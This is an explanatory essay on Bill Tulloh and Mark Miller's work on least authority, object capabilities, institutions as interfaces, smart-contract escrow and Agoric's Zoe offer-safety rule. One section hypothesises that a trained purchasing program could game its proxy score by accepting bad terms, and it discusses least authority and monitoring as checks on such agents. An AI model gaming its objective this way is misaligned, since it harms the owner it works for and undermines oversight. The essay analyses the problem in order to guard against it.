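# Bill Tulloh on Agoric's smart contracts as groundwork for cooperating AI agents

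## Least authority and institutions in the papers of 2004 to 2006

Bill Tulloh is an economist and a co-founder of Agoric, a company that builds a platform for smart contracts, which are programs whose behaviour enforces the terms of an agreement. Since the early 2000s he has worked, mostly with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller, on how people and programs that do not trust each other can cooperate safely. This question arises in markets, where strangers trade, and in computing, whenever a user runs code that a stranger wrote. It also arises with AI agents, systems that buy or negotiate on someone's behalf, but Tulloh and Miller worked out their first answers for ordinary programs and markets.

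Agoric (2018) listed four founders when it announced its first funding: Miller, Dean Tribble, Brian Warner and Tulloh. Liberty Fund's short biography, *Bill Tulloh*, describes Tulloh as "cofounder and economist". According to an older Agoric team page, Tulloh was a market manager at AMiX, which Agoric calls the first smart contracting system, and a lead researcher on the Virus Safe Computing project at George Mason University before Agoric. Neither Agoric's *Team* page nor its newer *Who We Are* page lists Tulloh. The newer page gives only "a glimpse" of about 20 people, so the omission does not settle whether Tulloh has left. Agoric's *Bill Tulloh* page lists two co-authored papers, and credit for their ideas belongs to all the authors jointly.

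In this work, authority means what a program or person can cause to happen, directly or through others. An office assistant with no right to sign cheques still has the authority to spend money if the manager signs whatever the assistant puts on the desk. Under the principle of least authority, each program or component should get only the authority its task needs. A family on holiday follows this principle by giving the neighbour who waters the plants a front-door key but not the code to the safe.

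An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives the right to use it. Similarly, a car key identifies one car and starts it, whereas the registration number only identifies the car. A smart contract is like a vending machine, which releases the can once the coins are in, without a shop assistant to check the payment.

### Why a request should carry its own authority

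Miller, Tulloh and the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro wrote *The Structure of Authority* for a 2004 conference and published it in 2005. The paper starts with the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and write the score to one file that the player picks. But on every widely deployed operating system of the time, a program ran with all the authority of the user who started it. Solitaire could delete any file the user could delete, search the user's email for something to sell, or install a back door and send spam from the machine. The game itself probably does none of this, but an attacker who exploits a bug in it can do everything the game is able to do. If Solitaire had only the authority it needs, about the worst an attacker could do is stop the game from running or falsify the score.

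Users could instead run the game as an applet, a small program with almost no authority, but then it could not even offer to save the score. They could also put it in a sandbox, which usually grants a fixed set of authorities from a policy file when the program starts. Miller and colleagues object to static sandboxing because a program's needs change as it runs, and nobody can list in advance the files that a user will want to open next week. Some sandboxes let the user add authority bit by bit, but this requires a stream of dialog boxes.

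The argument relies mostly on two Unix commands that both copy the contents of one file, foo.txt, into another, bar.txt. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) passes the two file names to cp as text, and cp looks up the files itself. To do that for any names a user might type, cp must already have the authority to read and write all of the user's files. When the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell looks up and opens the two files, then passes cat direct access to them, so cat needs only the right to read the first file and write the second. In practice Unix runs both commands with the user's full authority, so the example concerns what each design would make possible.

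The task is the same in both cases, so the least authority a program needs must also depend on how the request identifies the things it is about. If the request uses names, the program needs broad authority to look them up. Capabilities remove that need, because passing a capability both identifies the file and grants access to it.

The case against a separate security layer follows fairly directly from this. An administrator who allocates authority from outside would have to understand the duties of every component at every level of the system, and no single party has that knowledge. Miller and colleagues borrow this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no one entity holds the local knowledge on which people base their plans. When a party makes a request, it knows what the request is for, so it should grant the authority in the request itself, "just-in-time" instead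 of "just-in-case".

The paper applies this rule at four levels, the highest being the people in an organisation. Conventional systems already do fairly well at this level. Alan, Barb and Doug have separate accounts, and Barb can share some files with Alan when they work together. If an attacker tricks Alan into revealing a password, the damage is limited to what Alan could access.

One level down, among the applications on a desktop, the protection disappears. Barb's copy of Excel can do anything Barb's account allows, and so can a spreadsheet named killer.xls once Barb lets its macros, the small programs inside it, run. Doug opens the same file through a combination of two research prototypes, CapDesk and Polaris. CapDesk is a secure desktop written in Miller's capability language E. Polaris, an HP Labs system for existing Windows programs, starts each program in its own account with almost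 no authority. When Doug double-clicks killer.xls, the click both identifies the file to open and gives Excel the authority to edit it, typically with no other significant authority.

The paper uses a hypothetical email program, CapMail, as its example of how to divide authority among the modules inside an application. CapMail's startup module receives all of the program's authority and should do almost nothing except divide it among the other modules. The module for sending mail gets access to the mail server, for instance, while the encryption library does not get access to the address book.

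The lowest level consists of objects, bundles of code and data that act by sending each other messages. Suppose object A holds references to B and to C. A can send B a message that contains the reference to C, and from then on B can use C. Otherwise, B can hold a reference to C only if B created C, received the reference when B itself was created, or has had it since the system began. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can therefore never become connected. If a single object bridges the two groups, they can interact only as that object's code allows. This reasoning fails if objects can affect each other by some other route, such as a global variable that any code can change. Hardened JavaScript, the language of Agoric's later platform, closes off such routes.

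Miller and colleagues expect the reductions in exposure to attack at the different levels to multiply. They picture a grid with people or programs down the side and assets across the top, fill in each cell where a program can affect an asset, and treat the filled area as a rough measure of exposure. If, to use invented numbers, care at each of three nested levels left a fifth of the area filled, 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/125, of the original area would remain. They give no figures and admit that they do not yet know how to quantify any of this. The reductions are also limited. A flaw in CapDesk exposes all of Doug's assets, because CapDesk holds everything it hands out, and a flaw in the operating system exposes everyone's.

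Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that an access control system must let people distribute the rights they need to cooperate while limiting the spread of rights that create vulnerability. For example, Barb can work with Alan on one file without having to trust him with the rest.

### The burden of deciding what to grant

Somebody has to make all these grants, and the paper itself contains most of the case against the method. Miller and colleagues say that a torrent of security dialogs destroys usability, and that people do not use unusable security. Programmers also have to learn what the paper calls capability discipline, which most existing code does not follow. It differs from knowing the rules of object capabilities as playing chess well differs from knowing how the pieces move. Polaris can limit Excel's authority from outside, but every macro and library routine inside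 Excel still shares whatever authority Excel has. A carelessly written startup module also gives away what the finer divisions of authority were supposed to protect.

The best reply is that people already make most of these decisions. A user who wants to edit a file has to pick the file, and a programmer who wants one object to work on another has to pass a reference. If the same act also grants the authority, it takes almost no extra effort and no dialog box. The paper gives some evidence for this. Polaris users regularly ran with macros on because they no longer feared their documents. Several people who had learned capability discipline kept to it even in programs where security did not matter, and Miller and colleagues report that it makes code more modular and easier to maintain.

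This is convincing for spreadsheets and less so for email. An email program needs lasting access to a mail server whatever the user clicks on, and even the least authority it needs includes a dangerous combination of powers. Miller and colleagues call it the worst case they have identified among programs that ordinary users regularly run. Doug has to grant some of CapMail's authority by fixed configuration, which is the static method again, and then rely on CapMail's programmers not to abuse it. The burden of deciding therefore shrinks a great deal for programs that act on things the user points to, but much less for programs with broad, continuing duties. The paper's evidence comes from prototypes and from people who had already taken to the method, so it cannot show how far the burden would shrink in everyday use.

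### What a post office counter separates

A request can carry authority only if both sides agree on what a request looks like. Programmers call that agreement an interface, and they call it an abstraction boundary when it hides each side's details from the other. Tulloh and Miller (2006) apply the idea to markets in *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries*, a chapter in a volume honouring Don Lavoie, an economist of the Austrian school. Austrians such as Hayek had explained how abstract rules and prices let a competitive market use knowledge that no central planner could gather. Tulloh and Miller argue that the school had largely neglected the familiar arrangements around which people make their plans, such as shop fronts, standardised contracts and particular markets.

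Tulloh and Miller take their name for these arrangements from Ludwig Lachmann, an economist whose research Hayek shaped in London in the 1930s. Lachmann wanted to know how plans fit together when the future is unknowable and everyone expects something different. He answered that institutions give people fixed points to plan around. But institutions also have to change, so he separated fundamental institutions, the rules of property and contract, which hardly change, from secondary institutions, which markets keep producing and revising. Tulloh and Miller propose that secondary institutions are abstraction boundaries.

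Tulloh's best illustration came later, in a solo contribution to an online symposium, Liberty Matters' *Lachmann on Fundamental and Secondary Institutions* (2018). In his example, Claire wants to send her mother a birthday card, and Paul's only trade is delivering birthday cards from Claire to her mother. If the two happen to meet, their plans fit, but even a small change spoils the fit, such as Claire wanting to write to her sister instead or Paul turning out to serve only Alice's mother. A post office replaces this arrangement with a general form consisting of a sender, an envelope and an address. Claire does not have to explain why she is writing or learn how the letter travels.

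*The Coherence and Flexibility of the Institutional Order*, a later paper by Tulloh and Miller, restates the 2006 argument in terms of why, what and how. The why is the customer's reasons, the how is the provider's methods, and the interface fixes only the what. Because each side relies only on the interface, each is free to change. The post office can move its letters from trains to lorries. A rival carrier that accepts the same envelopes can take over Claire's business without upsetting her plans, and customers can use the post in ways that nobody foresaw.

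The later paper also describes how such an institution grows. Programmers may add operations to an interface as long as it still meets all its old obligations, which they call subtyping. A post office that introduces registered letters does the same thing, since people who send ordinary letters notice no difference. Lachmann had called this kind of growth "widening" an institution. He also compared the institutional order to an array of hinges, in which the attached parts can move a good deal while each hinge stays in place.

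Tulloh and Miller credit Hayek with the idea of protected domains. Property rules let people plan the use of their own belongings without interference, and programmers get a similar benefit from encapsulation, which keeps an object's data private to that object. The attention to the boundary itself comes from Lachmann, who remarked that people who post a letter may know "next to nothing" about how the post office works inside. Software adds experience with putting parts back together. Early programmers who simply cut large programs into pieces found the pieces hard to recombine, because each served a single purpose for a single client. Solomon Stein and Stefanie Haeffele-Balch, in their 2017 foreword to High's *Humane Economics* (2006), read the chapter as showing that complex code comes to resemble a system of property rights more than a central plan.

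With an interface, parties who distrust each other don't need to know or approve of each other's purposes. But an interface alone does not protect Claire from a carrier who opens her letters. The 2005 paper adds that if the client withholds authority the provider does not need, even a malicious provider can do only limited harm.

### Where institutions differ from interfaces

Tulloh conceded in 2018 that the 2006 chapter needed clarifying. In Liberty Matters' *Tulloh on Expectations and Institutions* (2018), a fellow discussant found the birthday card very helpful but doubted that Lachmann's theory of institutions would get much further attention, since Austrian economists mostly turn to Hayek on the subject. That forecast looks too pessimistic now that Gauderie (2026) has returned to the theory in *Praxeological Institutionalism*.

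A more serious difficulty is that institutions leave much more open than software does when something unexpected happens. A program typically rejects a request that its interface does not cover. Hingl and Shera (2025) argue in *Ideas, institutions, and incompleteness* that however carefully people prepare, situations will arise that the rules do not cover and that people can settle only afterwards. If a parcel arrives crushed and the sender and the carrier blame each other, a clerk may use some judgement, a manager may offer a refund, and a court may eventually decide who pays. People trust the post partly because of these ways of settling problems, which the form of sender, envelope and address does not cover.

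Tulloh had published ideas that could form a reply seven years earlier, in Liberty Matters' *Some Final Thoughts on Secondary Institutions* (2018). On this account, an interface should leave out some detail, because people need some knowledge of what others will do to coordinate, but plans that rely on very detailed knowledge succeed in fewer possible futures. Tulloh also resists treating the post office counter as a set of rules, since the rules belong to the fundamental institutions of property and contract. Lachmann held that the legal order, unlike the wider set of institutions, must have no gaps. Tulloh explains this with a hierarchy of rules, in which a general default applies where nothing more specific does. The dispute over the crushed parcel would then move from the counter to contract law.

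The reply works as a defence of thin interfaces, but it concedes that an interface is only part of what makes an institution dependable. Tulloh does not insist on the word "institutions" for the secondary kind. These texts discuss post offices rather than programs that enforce deals, but one can infer from them that a smart contract's users still need an agreed way to settle cases its code does not cover.

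## Electronic rights and decision alignment, 2013 to 2017

A shared interface lets strangers make requests of each other, but it does not make them keep a bargain. In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript*, Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh (2013) tried to do that with code. They described a contract as an agreed framework for rearranging rights between parties who distrust each other. They expected smart contracts to cover small, automated deals for which a legal contract is impractical, not to replace legal contracts altogether. They also wanted non-experts to write contracts that other non-experts could read, since otherwise programmers would replace lawyers as the expensive experts. JavaScript suited this aim because so many non-experts already used it.

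### What JavaScript lacked

The authors wanted a platform that was widespread, secure, distributed across machines and able to survive crashes. They thought JavaScript, though widespread, needed major extensions to meet the other three requirements. Their proposed platform, Dr. SES (short for Distributed Resilient Secure EcmaScript, after JavaScript's official name), combines three separate projects.

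Security comes from SES, the JavaScript subset that later became Hardened JavaScript. SES freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so other objects can't use them as side routes to each other. Its `confine` function runs a stranger's source code with access only to those harmless built-ins and any objects the caller passes in.

A library called Q lets an object on one machine send messages to an object on another. The sender immediately gets a promise, a placeholder that later turns into a result or an error. Within one machine, the language makes references unforgeable, but it cannot do so over an open network. Q therefore puts a long random string into a web address, so others can reach the object only if someone who knows the string shares it with them.

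Rights are also of little use if a machine crash erases them. The Ken system saves a program's state after each message it handles, and only then releases the outgoing messages. After a crash, the program resumes from the saved state, and everyone else notices only a delay. This was the least finished part of the platform. NodeKen, the JavaScript version, did not yet exist when the paper came out, and the underlying Ken code did not encrypt its messages. The authors call their account of the platform a progress report.

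### How a mint protects its money

Miller and colleagues treat an object reference as a kind of property right. They contrast this with access control lists, which work more like a club that admits members and regulates how each one uses a shared resource. They argue that such clubs, though often successful, break down as users and uses multiply. Under property rights, each owner controls a separate piece of the resource and trades it by contract.

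However, a reference by itself does not work well as money. If Alice gives Bob a reference, she keeps her own copy, but Bob does not consider himself paid until only he can spend the money. He also needs to count what he has received, and he does not care which particular dollars they are. The authors therefore build money out of references, in 20 lines of JavaScript.

The code centres on a mint, a function that creates purses. Each purse is an object that holds a balance. When Alice opens an account with $100, the bank calls the mint to create a purse holding 100 and gives her a reference to it. The bank keeps the mint. Alice's purse can only report its balance, create a new empty purse in the same currency, and take a deposit from another purse.

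Suppose Alice buys something from Bob for $10. She creates an empty purse, moves $10 into it and sends it to Bob with her order. Bob cannot tell whether the object he receives is a real purse. Even if it is, Alice may have kept a reference to it and could still empty it. He therefore tries to deposit the $10 into his own purse and releases the goods only if the deposit succeeds.

The deposit code protects against counterfeiting. All purses of one currency share a private table, which pairs each purse with a hidden function for lowering its balance. The deposit code looks up Alice's payment purse in the table. A fake purse, or one in another currency, has no entry, so the deposit fails. For a real purse, the code calls the hidden function, which fails if the balance would drop below zero. If the call succeeds, Bob's balance then rises by the same amount. The code also rejects negative amounts,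 so nobody can deposit minus $10 to move money from Bob's purse to Alice's.

Every check comes before the first change, so a failed deposit leaves all the balances unchanged. If Bob starts with nothing, a successful deposit changes the balances from $90, $10 and $0 to $90, $0 and $10, and the total is still $100. Customers can move money between purses, but only the mint can create a purse that starts with money in it. This also makes the mint the weak point. Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller (2015) warn in *Swapsies on the Internet* that, in a similar design, anyone with access to the mint can create money from nothing.

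### Alice and Bob trade through escrow

The payment purse protects Bob, but Alice has paid before she receives anything. The escrow exchange contract, another 22 lines of code, removes that risk by holding both sides of the trade until both have arrived. In the paper's example, Alice wants to swap $10 for 7 shares of Bob's stock. One issuer runs the mint code for dollars and another runs it for shares.

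Alice puts $10 into a new purse and creates an empty one for the shares. She sends both to the escrow agent, with the number of shares she requires and a way for her to cancel. Bob sends a matching set. The contract then tries to move Alice's $10 and Bob's 7 shares into two new escrow purses. If both deposits succeed, it transfers the money to Bob and the shares to Alice.

If Bob's purse holds only 5 shares, his deposit fails. The contract then cancels the exchange and returns Alice's $10 to the purse it came from. It also tries to refund Bob, but that fails harmlessly because his escrow purse is empty.

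Bob's side may also stop responding, perhaps because the stock issuer's machine is down. Alice can then cancel, and the exchange will succeed or fail "promptly", by which the authors mean once the machines are running and can reach each other. Cancelling does not guarantee a refund, since both deposits may already have gone through. The contract must treat every cancellation signal as a failure. Otherwise Alice could send a success message through the cancellation channel and collect Bob's shares without putting any money in escrow.

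The hardest detail is where the escrow purses come from. The escrow agent has no prior knowledge of either issuer, so it has to get a new money purse through Alice's or Bob's existing one. If it relied on Alice's, she could supply a fake that acknowledges deposits without moving any money, and she would get the shares for free. If it relied on Bob's, he could supply one that steals Alice's $10. All purses of one currency at one issuer share a single purse-making function, so the contract goes ahead only if Alice's and Bob's money purses have the same one.

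### What the two still have to trust

Alice and Bob may find a specialist agent for a contract as common as this one, but not for one they have written themselves. Miller and colleagues therefore describe a general contract host, which can run any contract written in the right form. Alice and Bob must agree on the issuers, the contract's source code, who takes which side, and a third party that both trust to run the code honestly.

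Bob sends the code to the host, which returns a single-use token for each side. He passes one token to Alice and tells her which contract and which side it is for. She has no reason to believe him, so she sends the host the token with the code and the side she thinks she has agreed to. The host rejects her request if either differs from its own record, and it starts the contract only when both sides have joined.

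This check lets Alice confirm that she is playing the contract she read. To know whether the contract is any good, she must still understand the code or rely on someone who does. The code also does not protect her from a dishonest host, which could empty the purse she sends. She would lose only $10, though, because she never hands over her main purse. The issuers are a bigger risk, since a dishonest one could wipe out everything she keeps with it.

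The 2013 paper examines only what happens if Alice or Bob cheats, and notes that a full analysis should consider every combination. Miller, without Tulloh, joined Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues in a more formal attempt, *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open Word*. They modelled a version in which the escrow agent tests the purses by making deposits of zero between them, and found the guarantee weaker than they had expected. A report of success does not show that everyone was trustworthy, because two dishonest purses can vouch for each other, and they concluded that no escrow program could rule this out. An honest party whose own purses are sound can still rely on the report. Success means that the exchange took place, and failure means that it did not and that the party's purses face no more risk than before.

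Traders probably care most about that guarantee. But the analysis assumes an error-free network and a program that runs one step at a time, so it supports the logic of the swap more than it supports the full 2013 contract, which includes delays and cancellations.

### The principal and agent problem

When Miller announced the 2013 paper on a JavaScript mailing list, Sam Tobin-Hochstadt asked why it left out the large literature on software contracts, which are checks that each part of a program behaves as the other parts require. In *New paper*, Miller (2013) replied with a footnote cut from the final draft, according to which software contracts are typically used to find bugs during development, while smart contracts protect people from misbehaviour. Tobin-Hochstadt disagreed, saying that software contracts are also used in finished products to catch errors and assign responsibility for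 them.

The difference between a bug and misbehaviour is central to *The Elements of Decision Alignment* by Miller and Tulloh (2016). They start by asking why anyone should expect an object to satisfy the wishes of another object that makes a request of it. Miller (2016) presented the ideas at a programming conference in Rome under the same title, with the subtitle "Large programs as complex organizations".

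Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal makes a request, and the agent who is supposed to carry it out may do something else. When someone sends a present by courier, the sender knows why it is being sent and the courier knows how to deliver it. This division of knowledge is the reason for using a courier, but it also makes the courier hard to supervise. Miller and Tulloh (2017) split the problem by time in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, their slides for a talk. Before the request, the sender wonders whether the courier can do the job; when making it, whether the courier will try; and afterwards, whether the courier is doing it.

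Economists focus on incentives, which align the agent's intentions with the principal's. Miller and Tulloh's broader term, "decision alignment", covers the use of any tools that make the agent's decisions and actions more likely to fit the principal's wishes. They list six kinds of tool, including "Incentives" (their quotation marks), and the slides present each kind as a step.

| Element in 2016 | Step in 2017 | Example among people | Example in software |
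|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Explain request | Ordinary language | An abstraction that hides how the work gets done |
| Rights | Allow actions | Law and contracts | Security and protection patterns |
| "Incentives" | Reward cooperation | People responding to prices | A machine learning system optimising an objective function |
| Static Inspection | Inspect internals | Accounting controls | Type checking and verification |
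| Dynamic Monitoring and Feedback | Monitor effects | Reviews and complaints | Testing |
| Trust and Reputation | Select agent | Trademarks | Code from a trusted developer |

The courier example covers nearly all of these. The sender picks a firm with a good reputation, hands over the parcel (which gives the firm the power to deliver or steal it), writes the address, pays, tracks the delivery and leaves a rating. Between paying and tracking, while the courier has the parcel, the slides list only "Hope and pray?" The example has no separate step for inspecting the firm's internals. The 2016 paper illustrates that element with a business that separates its front and back offices, so that some kinds of cheating require two people. Miller and Tulloh cite Barings, a bank that gave the trader Nick Leeson the privileges of both.

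### Combining rights with incentives

Miller and Tulloh expect most of the benefit to come from combining the tools, and their main example is combining rights with incentives. Some actions open to an agent would harm the principal, and some would benefit the agent. The greatest hazard comes from actions that do both, such as a courier stealing a parcel. A courier who loses the parcel also hurts the sender but gains nothing. Better pay often cannot remove all the temptation at a reasonable cost.

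Least authority offers another solution. Miller and Tulloh agree with critics who take "least" literally that nobody can fit an agent's rights exactly to its task, but they argue that the fit can be loose so long as it excludes acts that harm the principal and benefit the agent. For example, a Solitaire game with little authority could still falsify the score, but nobody gains much from that. This looser aim partly addresses the worry that deciding what to grant is a burden.

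Inspection can also catch bugs that testing misses, and vice versa. The slides show a loop that runs one step too far, which looks fine to a reader but fails a simple test. They also show code that does something special only when a variable equals 72374928, which passes every test but would look odd to a reader. Miller and Tulloh add a warning from Ka-Ping Yee's 2007 dissertation on voting machines, which treated the programmer as someone who might want to bias an election. Yee kept the program to about 400 simple lines and had experts review it for three planted bugs. The reviewers included either Miller or Tulloh, and no reviewer found all three.

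### When software has something to gain

The voting machine is an exception to how programmers usually think. Miller and Tulloh observe that economists assume human agents have their own interests, so a principal has to coax them, while people who study software generally assume that an object's intentions are benign and try to reduce accidents. A footnote makes an exception for computer security, which does consider intentional misbehaviour. In the voting machine case, the bad intentions are the programmer's, and the code carries them out.

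The 2016 paper and the slides mention machine learning but not AI by name. The paper's treatment of machine learning fits poorly with the benign assumption. Under "Incentives", Miller and Tulloh group learning systems with people who respond to prices, because both change their behaviour to do better on a measure someone else supplies. They add that the measure may be only a proxy for a complex set of goals.

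One can infer that the benign assumption is unsafe for software of this kind, whether or not the software wants anything. If a purchasing program is trained to close as many deals as possible, accepting bad terms would raise its score and cost its owner money, which is the overlap that Miller and Tulloh consider most dangerous. The owner can sometimes fix this by correcting the score, as with an ordinary bug, and that is easier than changing a person's interests. But Miller and Tulloh say that principals use such measures to serve goals they cannot otherwise articulate, so the owner may not know what the correct score would be.

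Choosing the program's rights also becomes harder. The sender of a parcel can guess that a courier might profit from theft, but the owner of a trained program may not know which harmful acts would raise its score. The owner would then have to grant fewer rights or monitor the program more closely. Reading the program is unlikely to reveal those acts, because a trained network does not contain a suspicious line like the one with 72374928.

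More recent work on AI uses similar ideas. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) argue that whether to delegate a decision to an AI system depends on its values, its accuracy and its "reach" (the acts available to it). Reach is close to what Miller and Tulloh call rights. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) uses the economists' framework to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost.

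The 2013 escrow contract relies on the issuers and the host being honest, but not on Alice or Bob being benign. If Alice sent a learning program to trade for her, the contract would protect Bob from the program just as it protects him from Alice. But it would not stop the program from spending her $10 on seven worthless shares.

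## Agoric's platform and offer safety since 2018

Agoric's four founders launched the company in May 2018. A news report of the launch, *A New Startup Has Zooko and Naval Betting on Better Crypto Contracts* (2018), says they planned a secure language based on JavaScript that would work with any blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can rewrite it. It offers an alternative to the 2013 escrow paper's contract host, the one third party that Alice and Bob both had to trust.

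Agoric credits Miller with the early papers behind smart contracts and with the language E. It credits Tribble with designing the contract and negotiation process at AMiX, and Warner with co-founding a secure storage system and co-writing a security review of the Ethereum blockchain. Its entry for Tulloh is about markets and lists AMiX and the Agorics Project on markets and computation, which he co-founded at George Mason University. The entry does not credit him with designing the language or Zoe, the component that holds traders' assets.

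### From a developers' platform to Ymax

Agoric's chain runs on proof of stake, in which the operators of its computers, called validators, put up BLD tokens as a security deposit. Agoric also uses BLD for fees and for votes on changes to the chain. Until 2025 users paid fees in IST, a dollar-pegged token from Inter Protocol, another project on the chain. In a vote that closed on 1 May 2025, about 76% backed winding Inter Protocol down and nearly all the rest abstained, according to Valopers' *Proposals of #93* (2025).

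The company was laying off staff at the same time. In an open letter on the Agoric forum, its chief executive, Tribble, told users about the layoffs and admitted that the plan to recruit JavaScript developers had "proved overly optimistic". JavaScript's popularity had been one reason for choosing it in 2013, but it had not brought in enough developers, and Agoric decided to build its own product.

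Mihailescu (2025), in *The Agoric Road Ahead*, describes Ymax as the first major application of Orchestration, Agoric's system for contracts that carry out steps on several blockchains. A user deposits USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, and signs once. Ymax then spreads the money over lending services such as Aave, Compound and Morpho. It opened to early users in February 2026 (Agoric, *Ymax Early Access is Live*, 2026). By 17 August users had deployed more than $16 million through it, although it was still in beta, according to Agoric's *$16M Is Deployed Through Ymax* (2026). The money included seven-figure sums from three investment firms, which Agoric takes as a sign that the firms checked Ymax carefully. One of them had already invested in Agoric, so its deposit is weaker evidence of careful checking than one from an unconnected firm would be.

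### How Hardened JavaScript limits code

All of this depends on a restricted form of JavaScript. Miller joined the committee that sets the JavaScript standard in 2007, and he and later Tribble championed the features needed to secure the language, according to Agoric. Agoric's documentation page *Hardened JavaScript* explains the restrictions through short examples.

Hardened JavaScript prevents tampering by freezing shared built-in objects, as SES already did in 2013. Suppose a function for changing passwords uses `includes`, a method that every list has, to check that the new password is not an old one. In ordinary JavaScript, other code in the program can replace `includes` with a version that sends the password to a thief and then returns "false", so the function appears to work normally. In Hardened JavaScript, the replacement fails.

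Next, it can load each piece of code into its own compartment, with its own set of global names, which code can use without being passed anything. In a browser, one such name is `fetch`, which gives access to the network, so even a function meant only to trim spaces from text could send data to a stranger. By default, a compartment contains the harmless built-ins but no `fetch`, file storage or control over the surrounding program. If code needs one of these powers, someone has to hand it over, as least authority requires. Compartments also leave out the clock and the random number generator. This suits a blockchain, where every validator must get the same result from the same code.

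Code inside a compartment could use the object that holds the compartment's global names as a side route by leaving messages on it. Agoric therefore also freezes that object in the compartments that load smart contracts.

These two steps protect what the system provides, but programmers also have to protect the objects they write. In the documentation's example, a point on a grid has two functions, `getX` and `getY`, which both return 1. Another object uses them to calculate the point's distance from the origin, about 1.414. In ordinary JavaScript, anyone with access to the point can replace `getX` with a function that returns text, which breaks the calculation. A subtler attacker replaces `getY` with a function that launches missiles and then returns 1, and nobody notices because the distance is still 1.414.

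If the programmer wraps the point in `harden` before handing it out, any attempt to replace either function causes an error. `harden` freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties. It does not freeze private variables, so a hardened object can still keep a running count. In an example from the documentation, a counter tracks the number of people in a room. The entrance guard gets only the function that adds one, and the exit guard gets only the function that subtracts one.

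But `harden` does not check the values callers pass in. If a caller starts the counter at the word "poison" instead of a number, adding one gives "poison1". A caller can also pass an object that runs the caller's own code when the counter tries to treat it as a number. The programmer has to write code that checks inputs at run time, and a contract without these checks is still open to attack.

### The fault behind the DAO theft

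In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. When an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the payment before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On Ethereum, sending money to another contract can run that contract's code before the sender's code continues. The attacker's contract used this to request the same withdrawal again, and the DAO paid again because the recorded balance had not changed. With a balance of 10, five requests made this way would pay out 50 before the DAO subtracted anything. Programmers call this re-entrancy because the second request enters the code before the first has finished.

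Connolly explained in *What's Next*, on joining the company in 2021, that Agoric's contracts avoid reentrancy attacks by sending messages that the recipient handles later. The sender gets a promise, the same kind of placeholder as in the 2013 design, and finishes its current step before any reply or new request can run. If the DAO had worked this way, it would have sent the payment and reduced the attacker's balance to zero in one uninterrupted step, leaving nothing for a second request to withdraw.

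A careless programmer can still reintroduce the problem. If the contract waits for confirmation of the payment before it reduces the balance, other requests can arrive before the balance has changed. Delayed messages make this danger easier to see because it arises only where the programmer chose to wait, but the programmer still has to put the steps in the right order.

### The rule that Zoe enforces

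Carefully designed languages reduce faults in contracts, but they cannot guarantee that a particular contract has none. Zoe is meant to protect users even when a contract is faulty. *Offer Safety* (Sills, 2020) presents Zoe as an answer to a problem Thomas Hobbes raised in the 1600s, that whoever performs first under an agreement has no assurance that the other side will follow.

A trader gives Zoe a proposal with up to three parts. The `give` part lists what the trader offers, `want` lists the least the trader will accept in return, and `exit` sets when and how the trader can leave. Without an exit rule, the trader can leave at any time. In the example from Agoric's documentation page *Offer Safety*, someone gives $100 and wants a particular event ticket.

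The trader submits the proposal to Zoe with the payment and an invitation to the contract. Zoe immediately puts the payment in escrow, returns a promise of a payout, and passes the proposal to the contract. The contract determines who should get what and instructs Zoe to update its records. According to Agoric's *Zoe Overview*, the contract receives only information about the assets, not the assets themselves.

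The proposal does not specify how the exchange will take place. Agoric's *Offer Enforcement* points out that "three wool for two bricks" could be a bid at an auction or one side of a private swap. This resembles the interface that Tulloh and Miller described at the post office counter, which fixes what people get and leaves the method open, although that comparison is an inference.

Before Zoe changes its records, it makes two checks. The new allocation must be safe for the traders, and the total amount of each asset must stay the same. The first check can be written as a formula. For each kind of asset k, let g(k) be the amount the trader gave, w(k) the amount the trader wants, and a(k) the amount the contract now proposes to leave the trader. Then the allocation is safe if

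a(k) ≥ w(k) for every k, or a(k) ≥ g(k) for every k.

Suppose Alice gives 10 units of A and wants at least 4 of B. Bob gives 4 of B and wants 10 of A. A faulty contract tries to leave Alice with 3 of B and none of A, and to give Bob 10 of A and the remaining unit of B. The totals are right, so this passes the second check. But Alice would have less B than she wanted and less A than she gave, so Zoe rejects the change. Its records still show 10 of A for Alice, which she can take back when she leaves.

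| Left for Alice | All she wanted? | All she gave? | Safe for Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 A and 3 B | No | No | No |
| 0 A and 4 B | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 A and 0 B | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 A and 2 B | No | No | No |
| 10 A and 4 B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row is unsafe because Alice did not agree to get half the goods and half her money back. She might welcome that outcome, but Zoe cannot tell whether half of each is worth as much to her as all of either. The last row is safe for Alice but not for Bob, who would give up his 4 of B and get nothing in return. A contract could give Alice this outcome only if someone else supplied the extra assets.

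The rule protects Alice at every moment of the trade. At the start, Zoe's records show exactly what she put in, so paying out that amount would give her a full refund, which is safe. Every later change to the records must also pass the test of leaving her with a safe amount, so whenever the trade stops, the amount on record for her is safe to pay out. The documentation's *Zoe Overview* calls the proposal an invariant, which in programming means a condition that stays true throughout.

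### What Alice no longer has to trust

In the 2013 design, the contract moved the money, so anyone who wrote a different contract had to get the escrow right again, and Alice had to trust that code with her $10. With Zoe, her proposal limits the harm a faulty or malicious contract can do to her $10. Agoric promises this to users and tells developers that bugs in their contracts will not cause users to lose their assets.

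The 2013 contract also had to check whether the purses that Alice and Bob supplied were genuine. On Agoric, whoever starts a contract names the issuer of each asset at the outset. A sample in *Design least authority interfaces*, an outside developer's guide, shows this. Alice still has to check that these are the issuers she means, but the escrow no longer depends on a purse from a stranger.

Alice still has to trust something, but much of her trust moves from each separate contract to Zoe, which many contracts share, and from one host to the chain's validators. The chain's consensus software tolerates dishonest validators as long as they hold less than a third of the voting power. The shift is an improvement because experts can examine one escrow program far more thoroughly than Alice can examine every contract she joins. But a fault in Zoe could expose the users of every contract that uses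 it at once, much as a flaw in CapDesk would expose all of Doug's files.

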